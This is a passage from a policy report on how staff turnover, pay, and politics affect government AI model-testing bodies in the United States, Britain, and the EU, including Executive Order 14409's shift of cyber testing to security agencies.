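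How staff work together matters too. In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues found that more competent federal offices had fewer delays, overruns and renegotiations in their service and construction contracts, and cooperation within the office seemed to be an important reason. If the same is true of testing, replacing several staff with equally able newcomers would still reduce output for a while.

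### What happens when an election replaces the staff

In Brazil, a new mayor can replace many of the people who run local services. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, compared towns where the mayor's party had narrowly lost an election with towns where it had narrowly won. Chance plays a large part in very close elections, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be alike, and any later difference between them is probably due to the change of party.

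In a 2018 draft, Akhtari and colleagues reported that when a new party took over a town, the replacement rate in its schools rose by 28 percentage points for headmasters and 11 for teachers. A year after the election, pupils in those schools had test scores 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 47th or 48th. For comparison, they cited successful programmes, such as smaller classes, that raise scores by 0.17 to 0.28 standard deviations.

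Staff turnover and test scores did not change at schools in the same towns that the mayor did not control, which suggests that new mayors' wider changes to budgets and priorities did not cause the harm to pupils. Towns with a new party spent a larger share of their budget on education for a time, and it made no difference whether the winner was on the left or the right. The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers less education, but this explained only part of the fall in scores. School staff also reported less training and weaker collaboration. Disruption therefore seems to do harm beyond any caused by the quality of the replacements.

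Two-thirds of the teachers had passed a civil service examination and had tenure, though the town could move them between schools. Politicians appointed about 60 per cent of the headmasters. Tenure for ordinary staff therefore did not fully protect the service when their managers changed. This is relevant to the American center, which kept engineers while it lost one director after another.

The Brazilian result is reliable but may not apply everywhere. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced it with only minor differences. He then applied the same method to Chile and found no effect on test scores, so a change of party does not always damage a service. The results may differ because mayors in the two countries replace different numbers of school staff.

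### Two research agencies that lost half their staff

The closest American parallel to a sudden loss of specialists is probably the Agriculture Department's relocation of two agencies. The Economic Research Service employs mostly economists, who study farming, food and trade, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture awards research grants. In June 2019 the Agriculture Secretary announced that most of their posts would move from Washington to the Kansas City region, about 1,500 kilometres away. Staff had about four months to decide whether to go. More than half left, according to GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022). By July 2020 each agency had about 150 permanent staff, down from more than 300 in 2016.

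The economists issued fewer research reports in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, and the number of journal articles they published fell by more than half, according to *Moving USDA research units from D.C. to K.C. made them less productive* (2023), a blog summary of the audit. But their regular forecasts for farm markets continued at the normal rate because the law requires them and managers prioritized them.

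At the grants agency, the median time to process a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235. Seven of the eight budget staff left in a single year. By the end of March 2020, the agency had made no payments on that year's capacity grants, which help universities maintain agricultural research. In earlier years, it had made a first payment on at least a third of these grants by then. Managers hired replacements and borrowed five budget staff from another part of the department, and the delay was about two months.

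Officials told GAO that hiring suffered because too few managers remained to make hiring decisions. The length of a vacancy is fixed in the formula, but in this case the departures made vacancies longer.

Two years after the move, both agencies had largely returned to their earlier staffing levels. The Economic Research Service had 168 economists, three more than before, and was producing about as many research reports as it used to. Experience took longer to rebuild. Before the move, 84 per cent of the Service's permanent staff had been there for more than two years. Afterwards, 66 per cent had been there for two years or less, and at the grants agency the figure was 79 per cent.

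GAO measured productivity by counting reports and timing grants, so the recovery is weak evidence of the quality of the work. The pandemic also began six months after the move and may account for some of the delays. But the department should have expected so many departures, because its own briefing papers had predicted that 65 to 75 per cent of staff at the economists' agency would leave. Its estimate of the savings still assumed that nobody would.

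A legislature can also remove a whole body of experts at once. The Office of Technology Assessment had advised the US Congress on science and technology since the 1970s. After Republicans won control of both chambers in the 1994 elections, Congress stopped funding the office, and it closed in 1995. Its reports are still available, but no staff remained to update them or answer members' questions about new technologies. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office created a larger science and technology team that does some of the same work.

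### The scientists who left in 2025

Scientists left the federal government in 2025 at a much higher rate than the earlier studies would suggest. The journal *Science*, quoted in beSpacific's *U.S. government has lost more than 10,000 STEM PhDs*, used OPM data to count 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health who left their federal jobs that year, or 14 per cent of all such employees at the end of 2024. Bolton and colleagues had found an average departure rate of 6.2 per cent for the whole workforce and 4.4 per cent for grades 13 to 15.

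Scientists were no more likely to leave than other federal workers, but they were much less likely to be replaced. In 2025, 335,192 people left the government, about 14.5 per cent of the 2,313,216 employed in September 2024, according to Eos, a science news magazine. The fall in total employment implies about one hire for every three departures. At 14 research agencies, however, 11 scientists with doctorates left for every one hired. The net loss was 4,224, which implies roughly 4,650 departures and 420 hires. A lack of money was probably not the main obstacle to hiring, since Congress largely rejected the administration's proposed cuts to science agencies for fiscal 2026, as Government Executive reported.

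Layoffs accounted for few of these departures. Retirement and resignation were the most common reasons at most agencies, according to *Ph.D.s in STEM, Health Roles Fled Federal Agencies* (2026), although some people whom OPM recorded as leaving voluntarily feared being fired. Stand Up For Science (2026), an advocacy group, cites the same analysis in putting the loss at 106,636 years of federal experience across the 14 agencies. If that figure covers everyone who left, they averaged about 23 years each, so many were probably near retirement. A testing unit founded in 2023 has no staff like that, so its losses would look different.

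NIST, which houses the American center, had shrunk by 15 per cent between the change of government and March 2026, according to APS News (2026), which also used OPM's data. The National Science Foundation had lost over 30 per cent of its staff and the federal workforce as a whole about 10 per cent. NIST had roughly 3,400 employees before the change, so its reduction was about 510 people. That is close to the 497 whose jobs were reportedly at risk in February 2025. NIST went on to dismiss only 73 people at that time, so most of the reduction came by other routes.

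This does not show how many testers left. The science agencies' largest losses were in administration and in programme management and analysis. But a testing unit also needs people to run its recruitment, contracts and access agreements, and the Agriculture Department's experience suggests that losing those staff makes all other vacancies last longer.

Larger totals of job losses are less informative. E&E News' *Trump slashed 95,000 jobs across science agencies* reports an earlier version of the Partnership for Public Service's count, which found that nearly 95,000 workers had been lost by December 2025. That was almost 12 per cent of the workforce counted, which must therefore have been about 800,000 people, most of whom cannot be scientists.

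### How far this applies to a small AI testing unit

The departure rates from the older studies are almost certainly too low for AI testers. If a unit of 30 people left at the same rate as other staff in grades 13 to 15, it would lose one or two in a normal year, and a new president would make no noticeable difference. At the 2025 rate for scientists, it would lose about four. Few people in either group could have multiplied their pay by moving to a company, as many AI engineers can.

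Party politics may matter less to testers than to the officials in these studies, but testers' attachment to the mission could lead them either to leave or to stay. Some would leave if they could no longer publish a warning about a dangerous model. Others would stay to influence the decision from inside, as many officials did under President Reagan, according to research that Bolton and colleagues cite.

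Delay does more harm in testing than in agricultural research. An economist can publish a report six months late and a university can wait two months for a grant, but a test that misses the weeks before a model's release can no longer affect it. Tests can also become too easy for new models within a year or so, so a unit that spent two years rebuilding its staff would have to rebuild its tests as well.

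Low morale would also be harder to detect in a testing programme than in procurement, where the overrun from a badly supervised contract appears in the accounts. When a discouraged tester tries fewer prompts or stops an attempt early, the model looks safer, and officials who hoped for a reassuring answer would have little reason to question it.

Gailmard and Patty's theory applies only in part. The laboratories value skill at eliciting a model's abilities, so a tester has a reason to keep learning it even in a badly run agency. The theory applies better to work that only the government needs, such as building private tests from classified information, writing down methods for a successor, or getting to know the officials who will use the results. A tester who expects to leave soon gains little from this work, which is what a successor would miss most.

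The statutory farm forecasts also suggest that managers who are short of staff protect the work outsiders expect to see. A testing unit in the same position could keep issuing reports with its existing tools while it stopped developing new ones. Outsiders would notice only when models had become too capable for the old tests to measure. The American center's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, for example, cannot show whether the center was still building tests for the following year.

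No study has measured whether a developer shares less with a government after its contacts there leave. A drop in sharing seems likely where access is voluntary and depends on a few people, but a formal agreement with clear security terms should make the drop smaller.

### What turnover can add

Some departures help a testing unit. AI changes so quickly that a person who arrives from a laboratory may know techniques that nobody in government has used. The formula can allow for this. Suppose that a tester's skills fall behind the newest methods at a steady rate, costing a share *d* of full output for each year since arrival. The post then delivers

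(*T* − *r*/2 − *dT*²/2) / (*T* + *h*).

If *d* is 10 per cent and learning and hiring still take six months each, output is highest when people stay for about 3.4 years. Eight-year stays then give 54 per cent of full output, compared with 62 per cent for two-year stays. If *d* is 5 per cent, the best length is five years. Nobody has measured *d* for AI testers, and it could be close to zero in a unit that gives its staff time to learn and regular access to new models. But the calculation shows that the longest careers are not necessarily the most productive.

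People who move between government and AI laboratories take useful knowledge with them in both directions. A former government tester who joins a company knows what a government needs from an early model and whom to call when something goes wrong. These moves also create conflicts of interest that make such people hard to hire, so the benefit depends on rules that let them work on at least some companies' models.

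Replacing a poor performer can quickly make up for the output lost to the vacancy and training. Under the original formula, a post whose successors each stay two years delivers 70 per cent of full output on average with those losses included, so replacing anyone who delivers less is worthwhile. If successors stay four years, the threshold rises to 83 per cent. A tester whose careless work makes a dangerous model look safe may have negative value. The gains from replacement depend on managers choosing the right person to remove, which mass dismissals and general buyouts do not let them do.

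The relocated agencies show some signs of renewal. The grants agency processed the next year's competitive proposals faster than in any of the previous five years, though officials said many factors affect the timing. Scores for staff engagement and satisfaction at the Economic Research Service fell from 67 in 2018 to 37 in 2019, then reached 79 in 2021. At the grants agency they fell from 45 to 20, then rose to 70. Part of the rise is probably because the unhappiest people had left and most of the new staff had chosen the job knowing where it was. The agencies had also begun to let many people work from home, which made recruitment easier, but testers who handle classified material or unreleased models can rarely work from home.

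## How have the United Kingdom and the European Union staffed their AI testing?

Britain's AI Security Institute has kept operating through a change of governing party, another change of prime minister and the break-up of its ministry. The European Union's AI Office has had no comparable political disruption, but it has struggled to hire. Neither offers higher salaries than the American center, so comparing the three helps separate the effects of pay from those of politics.

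### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth and soon known as the Frontier AI Taskforce. That November, when Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, it began with £100 million, more than double the €46.5 million for the EU AI Office.

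The institute is a directorate, an ordinary division of a ministry. It was created without an Act of Parliament, which made it quick to set up. Hogarth told Transformer that freedom from much of Westminster's bureaucracy let it act like "great startups within government". But a minister can rename, move or close it quickly too, and it has no legal power to demand a model from a company.

The institute also has no statute of its own requiring it to report to Parliament. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute's staff for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The committee's chair complained in September that the institute had taken almost two months to reply and then proposed a date when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

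### Staff and salaries

The institute had about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff. By 2026, it had more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* put the total at roughly 100 employees in May 2026, but that probably counts only technical staff. Otherwise, the institute would have lost more than half its employees in nine months while still recruiting.

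According to the 2025 figures, just over a third of the staff were technical. Others worked on policy, strategy and operations, and several came from the prime minister's office or the national security community.

In September 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for researchers to attack the safeguards of AI models. The advert, *Misuse Red Team*, lists five pay levels. The dollar figures below use the exchange rate implied by the Times article, about $1.33 to the pound.

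| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total | Total in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150 to £35,150 | £65,000 to £75,000 | $87,000 to $100,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645 to £47,645 | £85,000 to £95,000 | $113,000 to $127,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380 to £53,380 | £105,000 to £115,000 | $140,000 to $153,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395 to £60,395 | £125,000 to £135,000 | $167,000 to $180,000 |
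| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | $193,000 |

The technical allowance lets the institute pay far more than the ordinary civil service without changing the civil service's base pay scales. At the top level, it nearly doubles the salary. Staff receive the allowance in their normal pay, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to base salary. At level 7, that contribution is about £21,600 a year. It would be about £42,000 if it covered the whole salary.

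The British government has not matched the laboratories' pay. Even with the allowance, the highest British salary is slightly below the American federal ceiling of $197,200. An engineer who chose the institute over Anthropic's alignment post in San Francisco would give up about $313,000 in salary over two years, almost the same as the $306,000 for one who chose the American center. The institute probably has an easier time competing with local employers, because technical salaries are generally lower in London than in California.

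Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a much larger pool of candidates than the American center. The center's testing post was open only to citizens, while AISI may be able to hire people of any nationality. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, is a 25-year-old American who went there after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Security vetting limits this advantage for some jobs. According to AISI, the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who has just arrived from abroad can therefore start on unclassified work but may wait years to see the most sensitive intelligence.

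The institute also takes people on secondment and has hired senior staff from companies whose systems it tests. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had also worked at OpenAI. Jade Leung, who in June 2026 was its chief technology officer and also advised the prime minister on AI, had led OpenAI's governance team. In the United States, by contrast, Collin Burns reportedly lost the director's job because he had worked for Anthropic.

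Friederike Grosse-Holz went from the institute to the EU's AI Office, and at least two people moved the other way in 2025. Antony Declercq, the institute's former head of institutional strategy, joined RAND Europe, a research organisation, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*. These cases are too few to show how many testers leave for the laboratories, which matters more.

### Is the British budget really eight times the American one?

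The Associated Press reported that the American center's $10 million a year was about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The British institute, AISI, gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, which is about $88 million, or nearly nine times the American figure.

The two sums may not cover the same things. The institute advertises more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. If it paid all of that from one year's £66 million, it would have £51 million left for its own work, and the ratio would fall to just under seven. If the grants are spread over several years or funded separately, the ratio is closer to nine. On the American side, guest researchers and others paid from elsewhere may do work that the $10 million doesn't fund.

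Computing widens the gap between the institute and the American center. The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, in the AI Research Resource and a programme to build a very large supercomputer. It shares those machines with other researchers, so the figure describes the scale of the equipment and is not an addition to the institute's budget. The American center rented servers to test GLM-5.2.

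Other sources give larger British figures. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, mentions £240 million that the institute received in 2025, and The New York Times reported £360 million in government money. At £66 million a year, these sums would last about three and a half years and five and a half years respectively. They are probably totals for several years, and they may overlap.

If all 250 staff had been on the top salary, salaries and pension contributions would have cost less than £42 million a year, leaving £24 million for payroll taxes, computing and everything else. Most staff earn much less than that. At the American center, paying 50 people the federal maximum salary would use up almost the whole budget.

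The gap between the British and American budgets will probably grow. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spreads the money over three years, the institute's annual budget will rise by about 60 per cent to £106 million, some 14 times the American one. techUK, a trade association for technology companies that had requested the increase, welcomed it in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

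### Three tests of political survival

The institute faced its first change of government in July 2024, when Labour defeated the Conservatives after 14 years in opposition. The new prime minister, Keir Starmer, kept the institute and its chair. He also kept its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created the year before, and moved more of the government's digital work into it, as BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* describes. In August 2024, Labour shelved a supercomputer planned for Edinburgh, but it revived the project in 2025.

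In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team at the institute to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, starting with problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, but Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

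Kyle mostly kept his promise of continuity. The institute continued to test for chemical, biological and cyber dangers. It still lists human influence and societal resilience among its research areas, and it has published a large study of how AI models persuade people. The clearest loss was its work on bias. Kyle also presented the institute as part of the government's plan for growth, and told Parliament ten days later that the benefits of AI depended on reducing its risks (UK Parliament, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The American government made a similar shift towards security and commerce that June, but Howard Lutnick, unlike Kyle, attacked the earlier safety work when he announced the change.

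The third test was more disruptive. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Labour leader and became prime minister on 20 July 2026. One of his first acts was to break up the science ministry. The institute went to the Cabinet Office, cyber policy to the culture department, and science to an enlarged business department. According to The Record, a cyber security news site, this separated AI security from cyber policy for the first time. Much of the institute's testing concerns hacking, so its staff now have to work across a new departmental boundary.

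The move also brought the institute closer to the prime minister. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* lists it as part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside an AI Taskforce that directs the government's strategy. Kanishka Narayan, whose responsibilities as a junior minister under Starmer had included the institute, kept responsibility for AI and was promoted to cabinet level, according to Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). In late November the institute's website still described it as part of the old ministry, perhaps because the reorganisation had made little difference to daily work or because nobody had updated the page.

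The institute's leadership changed during 2026. In June it had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. By September the director was Henry de Zoete, who had been an adviser in Downing Street to Sunak, the Conservative prime minister whom the Labour government had defeated. Leung became vice-chair on 23 September and security adviser to the new taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November de Zoete shared the title of director with Nate Burnikell, who co-signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) with him. The American center had as many changes of director, but unlike the institute it did not have a chair and a chief scientist who stayed through them.

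Burnham asked the institute to publish that letter, which briefed him on the growing risks of AI. He also created a cabinet committee on AI and offered the institute's expertise to other countries, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out. His request to publish is the opposite of the White House instruction to stop publishing, but he wants an international agreement on AI safety, and an alarming letter helps his case. The institute's freedom to publish has not yet been tested under a prime minister whom the results would embarrass, and such a prime minister could easily interfere now that the institute is in the prime minister's own office.

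### A stable staff with nothing to test

In September 2026 the institute had trouble getting access to new American models, despite its good relations with British ministers. Politico, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. In a letter that month, quoted in ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute wrote that Anthropic was keeping its Mythos 5.1 model within the United States. Five months earlier, the institute had been the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos Preview.

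Narayan announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, so it is uncertain how much testing time the institute lost. Narayan admitted that a country that depends on other people's technology cannot count on any such arrangement lasting.

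A decision in Washington can stop British testers from examining a model in the weeks before its release, even if they keep their jobs, tools and budget. More staff would not solve this, because the institute's agreements with developers are voluntary and the only major developer based in Britain, Google DeepMind's London operation, belongs to an American company.

### How the AI Office hires

The European Union's AI Act gives the Commission legal power over AI developers, and the AI Office, which the Commission established in 2024, has to recruit the staff to use that power.

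The European Commission's permanent officials pass an open competition and can normally stay until they retire. Its temporary agents fill vacant posts "for a set amount of time" (European Commission, 2025) or do highly specialised work. Contract agents have fixed-term contracts on a separate and generally lower pay scale. National governments can also lend the Commission civil servants, known as seconded national experts, and continue to pay them.

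The AI Office has relied heavily on contract agents for technical work. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, starting with the March call described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*. In summer 2026 it opened a call for about 40 contract agents for 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists posts for people who can test models, study attacks on them or assess chemical, biological and cyber risks. But some of the 40 posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, and the Commission may postpone or cancel any of the posts if the 2027 budget falls short.

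Applicants to the EU's AI Office must register in a general recruitment database and then fill in a separate form for the office. When a post becomes vacant, officials search the forms and may invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test or an interview. Passing the test does not guarantee a job. Applicants must be EU citizens, which excludes experienced British and American testers as well as foreign researchers who have lived in the EU for years. They must also have a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second.

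These rules help explain why hiring has been slow. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. His organisation wants a larger AI Office, but his account is plausible because a delay of several months would lead candidates with competing offers to take them. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said there were very few AI experts with European nationality. Officials also face informal pressure to balance hiring among nationals of the 27 member states.

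EU salaries are lower than those in London before tax. Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in recent EU postings, but EU staff pay little tax. An employee on the British institute's top salary keeps about £89,000 (roughly $118,000) after income tax and national insurance, before pension contributions. Take-home pay at the top of the two scales may therefore be fairly close, and both are far below what a laboratory offers.

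In autumn 2025 the European Commission's AI Office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, nine months after applications for the adviser's post closed. It had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, for a total of at least 160. Several months into 2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had "more than 140" staff, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Unless the true number was well above 140, the Office had missed its target.

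### Forty people and the AI Act

Virkkunen said the safety unit, which tests the most capable models, had just over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security. The Office's other units work on compliance, innovation and the use of AI in industry and science, so its total headcount greatly overstates its capacity for testing.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, assess and reduce their risks to society at large, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to correct a problem and propose fines. The maximum fine for general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The better-known 7 per cent maximum applies to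 banned uses of AI. European officials can now require access to models, which the British institute has to negotiate.

The Office's right to access models is clearest for those already on the European market. A company that has not yet offered a model to European customers could argue that this right does not apply, which would exclude much pre-deployment testing. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, European officials also depended on the company's goodwill for access. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU cyber security agency that supports the Commission.

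The workload is large for a unit of this size. By September 2025, 27 companies had signed the code of practice on complying with the rules. The unit would have about one and a half people per company if it supervised only those. Few of the 27 make frontier models, so officials can concentrate on those, but a single thorough evaluation can occupy several specialists for weeks, and the same unit has to investigate possible violations. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone. The entire Office will have around 180 even if the Commission fills all 40 new posts in 2027.

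The Act provides two ways to supplement the Office's staff. A scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the Office to a model that may pose a serious risk across the Union, and the Commission can appoint outside experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to carry out evaluations on its behalf. A contractor with a strong biology team could spare the Office a long search for virologists, but the Office would still need its own experts to judge the results, especially if a company challenged a fine in court.

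### Job security in London and Brussels

British testers have limited legal protection against dismissal. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, most employees, including civil servants, can claim unfair dismissal only after two years of service. A newer law cuts this to six months from January 2027. But someone dismissed for whistleblowing or for their political opinions can bring a claim from the first day. If a claim succeeds, the tribunal usually awards compensation and seldom gives the person their job back.

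When Labour took office in July 2024, the institute was eight months old and the original taskforce just over a year. Anyone who had joined from outside the civil service had served less than two years, so the new government could have dismissed most of the technical staff with little legal risk. The American center's probationary staff were in a similar position seven months later. The British testers kept their jobs because no minister tried to remove them.

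The law probably helped indirectly. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after fair and open competition, with special rules for a small number of political advisers. A new minister can't bring in loyal managers to run a directorate, as a new American administration can, and so has one less reason to remove the existing ones.

A contract agent of the kind the EU's AI Office wants serves nine months of probation and can challenge a dismissal through an internal complaint and then in the EU's General Court. The larger risk is that the contract will run out. The first contract lasts a year, and extensions can bring the total to six years. The European Commission (2026) describes six years as the general limit for contract agents in any EU institution, with exceptions for some agencies and offices. After that, even a tester who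 does good work has to win a different kind of post or leave.

A unit made up entirely of contract agents who stayed the full six years would lose about 17 per cent of its staff every year because of the six-year limit. By comparison, the US government lost 14 per cent of its employees with doctorates in science and health fields in 2025, an exceptionally bad year. The European losses would be easier to manage because managers would know the departure dates in advance. By the formula in the previous section, the unit would deliver 88 per cent of full output if each post stayed vacant for half a year after a departure, or 96 per cent if each successor arrived on time.

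If the 27 specialists recruited in 2024 have the standard terms, most of them will reach the limit around 2030, and the 2027 recruits will reach it in 2033. To avoid losing so many testers at once, the Office would have to begin replacing them a year or more early, or move the best into longer posts.

### Other national institutes

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to The New York Times. Smaller institutes may be able to get from larger ones some of the skills they cannot maintain themselves. The British and Australian institutes share information about model capabilities and research findings under a May 2026 agreement, and DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* raises the possibility of staff exchanges. An Australian engineer on a six-month exchange in London could learn elicitation methods that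 nobody has written down.

### What could explain British stability?

The main differences between the three bodies are easier to see side by side.

| | British institute | EU AI Office | American center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known staff | About 250 in 2025; over 100 technical by 2026 | Over 140 in 2026; over 40 in the safety unit | No public figure |
| Technical salaries | $87,000 to $193,000 | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed | $121,785 to $197,200 |
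| Nationality | Nearly all | EU citizens | US citizens for the testing post |
| Typical limit on a technical post | None in the 2026 advert | Six years | Four years for the testing post |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Compulsory under the AI Act since August 2026 | Voluntary |
| Change of party in power since it began | One, in 2024 | No direct equivalent | One, in 2025 |

Pay explains little of the difference between Britain and the United States, because their salary ceilings are nearly the same. The difference is not due to a special statute either, since the British institute has survived without one. Individual legal protection also cannot explain what happened in 2024, because few of the British testers had much of it at the time.

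Money is probably part of the explanation. A budget seven to nine times as large supports a bigger staff, which can lose several people without losing a whole specialism. Funding promised for several years also lets managers offer recruits more job security. Being able to hire from more nationalities makes it easier to replace people who leave. These advantages account for the institute's size and some of its resilience to ordinary resignations, but they do not explain why successive governments chose to keep funding it.

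The most plausible reason is that both main parties wanted the institute. A Conservative government created it, and Labour expanded it, used its findings and eventually gave it a director who had worked for the Conservatives. President Trump, by contrast, came to office promising to revoke Biden's order on AI. Britain also replaces far fewer people when a government changes. No one can say which factor mattered more, because both were present in Britain in 2024 and absent in the United States in 2025. A hostile British government might find the institute easy to silence, because it has no statute and sits in the prime minister's office.

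No European government has yet tried to weaken the AI Office by removing its staff, so the European case does not show whether the Office could keep them through political turnover. A new Commission took office in December 2024, but Ursula von der Leyen remained its president, and it had good reason to carry out a law that the Union had just passed. The AI Act should make the Office harder to abolish, because the Commission would still have to enforce the rules. But the Act does not guarantee enough testers, as the vacancies of 2025 showed.

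## Can security agencies, private evaluators or the companies do the testing instead?

A government that can't keep enough testers can ask someone else to test the models. Security agencies already have cleared staff and secure buildings, private evaluators can set their own pay scales, and the companies know their models best.

| Tester | Who grants access | Who pays | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
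| Security agency | The developer, sometimes under government pressure | Taxpayers | Officials, and the developer if they choose to share |
| Non-profit evaluator | The developer | Mostly donors | The developer, then usually the public |
| Commercial evaluator | The developer | Investors and customers, including developers | The customer, which decides what to publish |
| The developer itself | Nobody needs to | The developer | The developer, which decides what to publish |

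### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave security agencies the leading role in cyber testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. CISA defends civilian government networks and helps organisations such as hospitals and utilities protect theirs.

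They had 60 days to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. They also had to choose a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it.

The order also called for a voluntary framework that would let developers ask whether a model is covered. If it is, they could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

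NIST, which houses the American testing center, is only consulted on the design of the process. The NSA's director isn't required to consult it about individual models. Before the order appeared, the spy agencies and the Commerce Department apparently disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

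An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Thirty days allows one thorough evaluation on the timetable AISI described in 2024, but leaves little time to retest after the developer changes its safeguards.

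Companies have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, pointed out that a developer that declines to hand over a model still can't refuse the label, which is based on a benchmark the developer cannot see or contest. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the public lost access to both. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

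*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. If they are right, the quality of the government's tests matters even more, because a mistaken result could delay a product worth billions of dollars.

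### What the security agencies know and lack

The NSA is the strongest candidate for the cyber testing. Its staff break into foreign networks as part of their job, so they can judge whether an attack would succeed against a defended system. AISI's practice range could not show this for Mythos Preview. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that in April 2026 both the NSA and CAISI had access to that model but CISA did not.

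However, the NSA also wants to use the models it would test. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), which cites The New York Times, the agency has experimented with Mythos to test American military defences and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA can still measure a model's hacking ability accurately, but because it benefits from that ability, it has less reason than a civilian tester to recommend restricting the model or to tell a software company about a flaw.

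Developers may also hesitate to give an unreleased model to the NSA because the agency is part of the Defense Department, which has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic. The NSA obtained exceptions that let it keep using Anthropic's models, but parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute. A decision elsewhere in government can therefore interrupt access for security agencies as well as foreign institutes.

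CISA is in a worse position. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. The Brennan Center is a critic of the administration, and its staffing figure is not an official count. If the figure is roughly right, the loss of staff probably does more harm after a test than during one, because a small team can design a benchmark, but CISA needs many more people to warn hospitals and utilities about what a new model can do and help them prepare.

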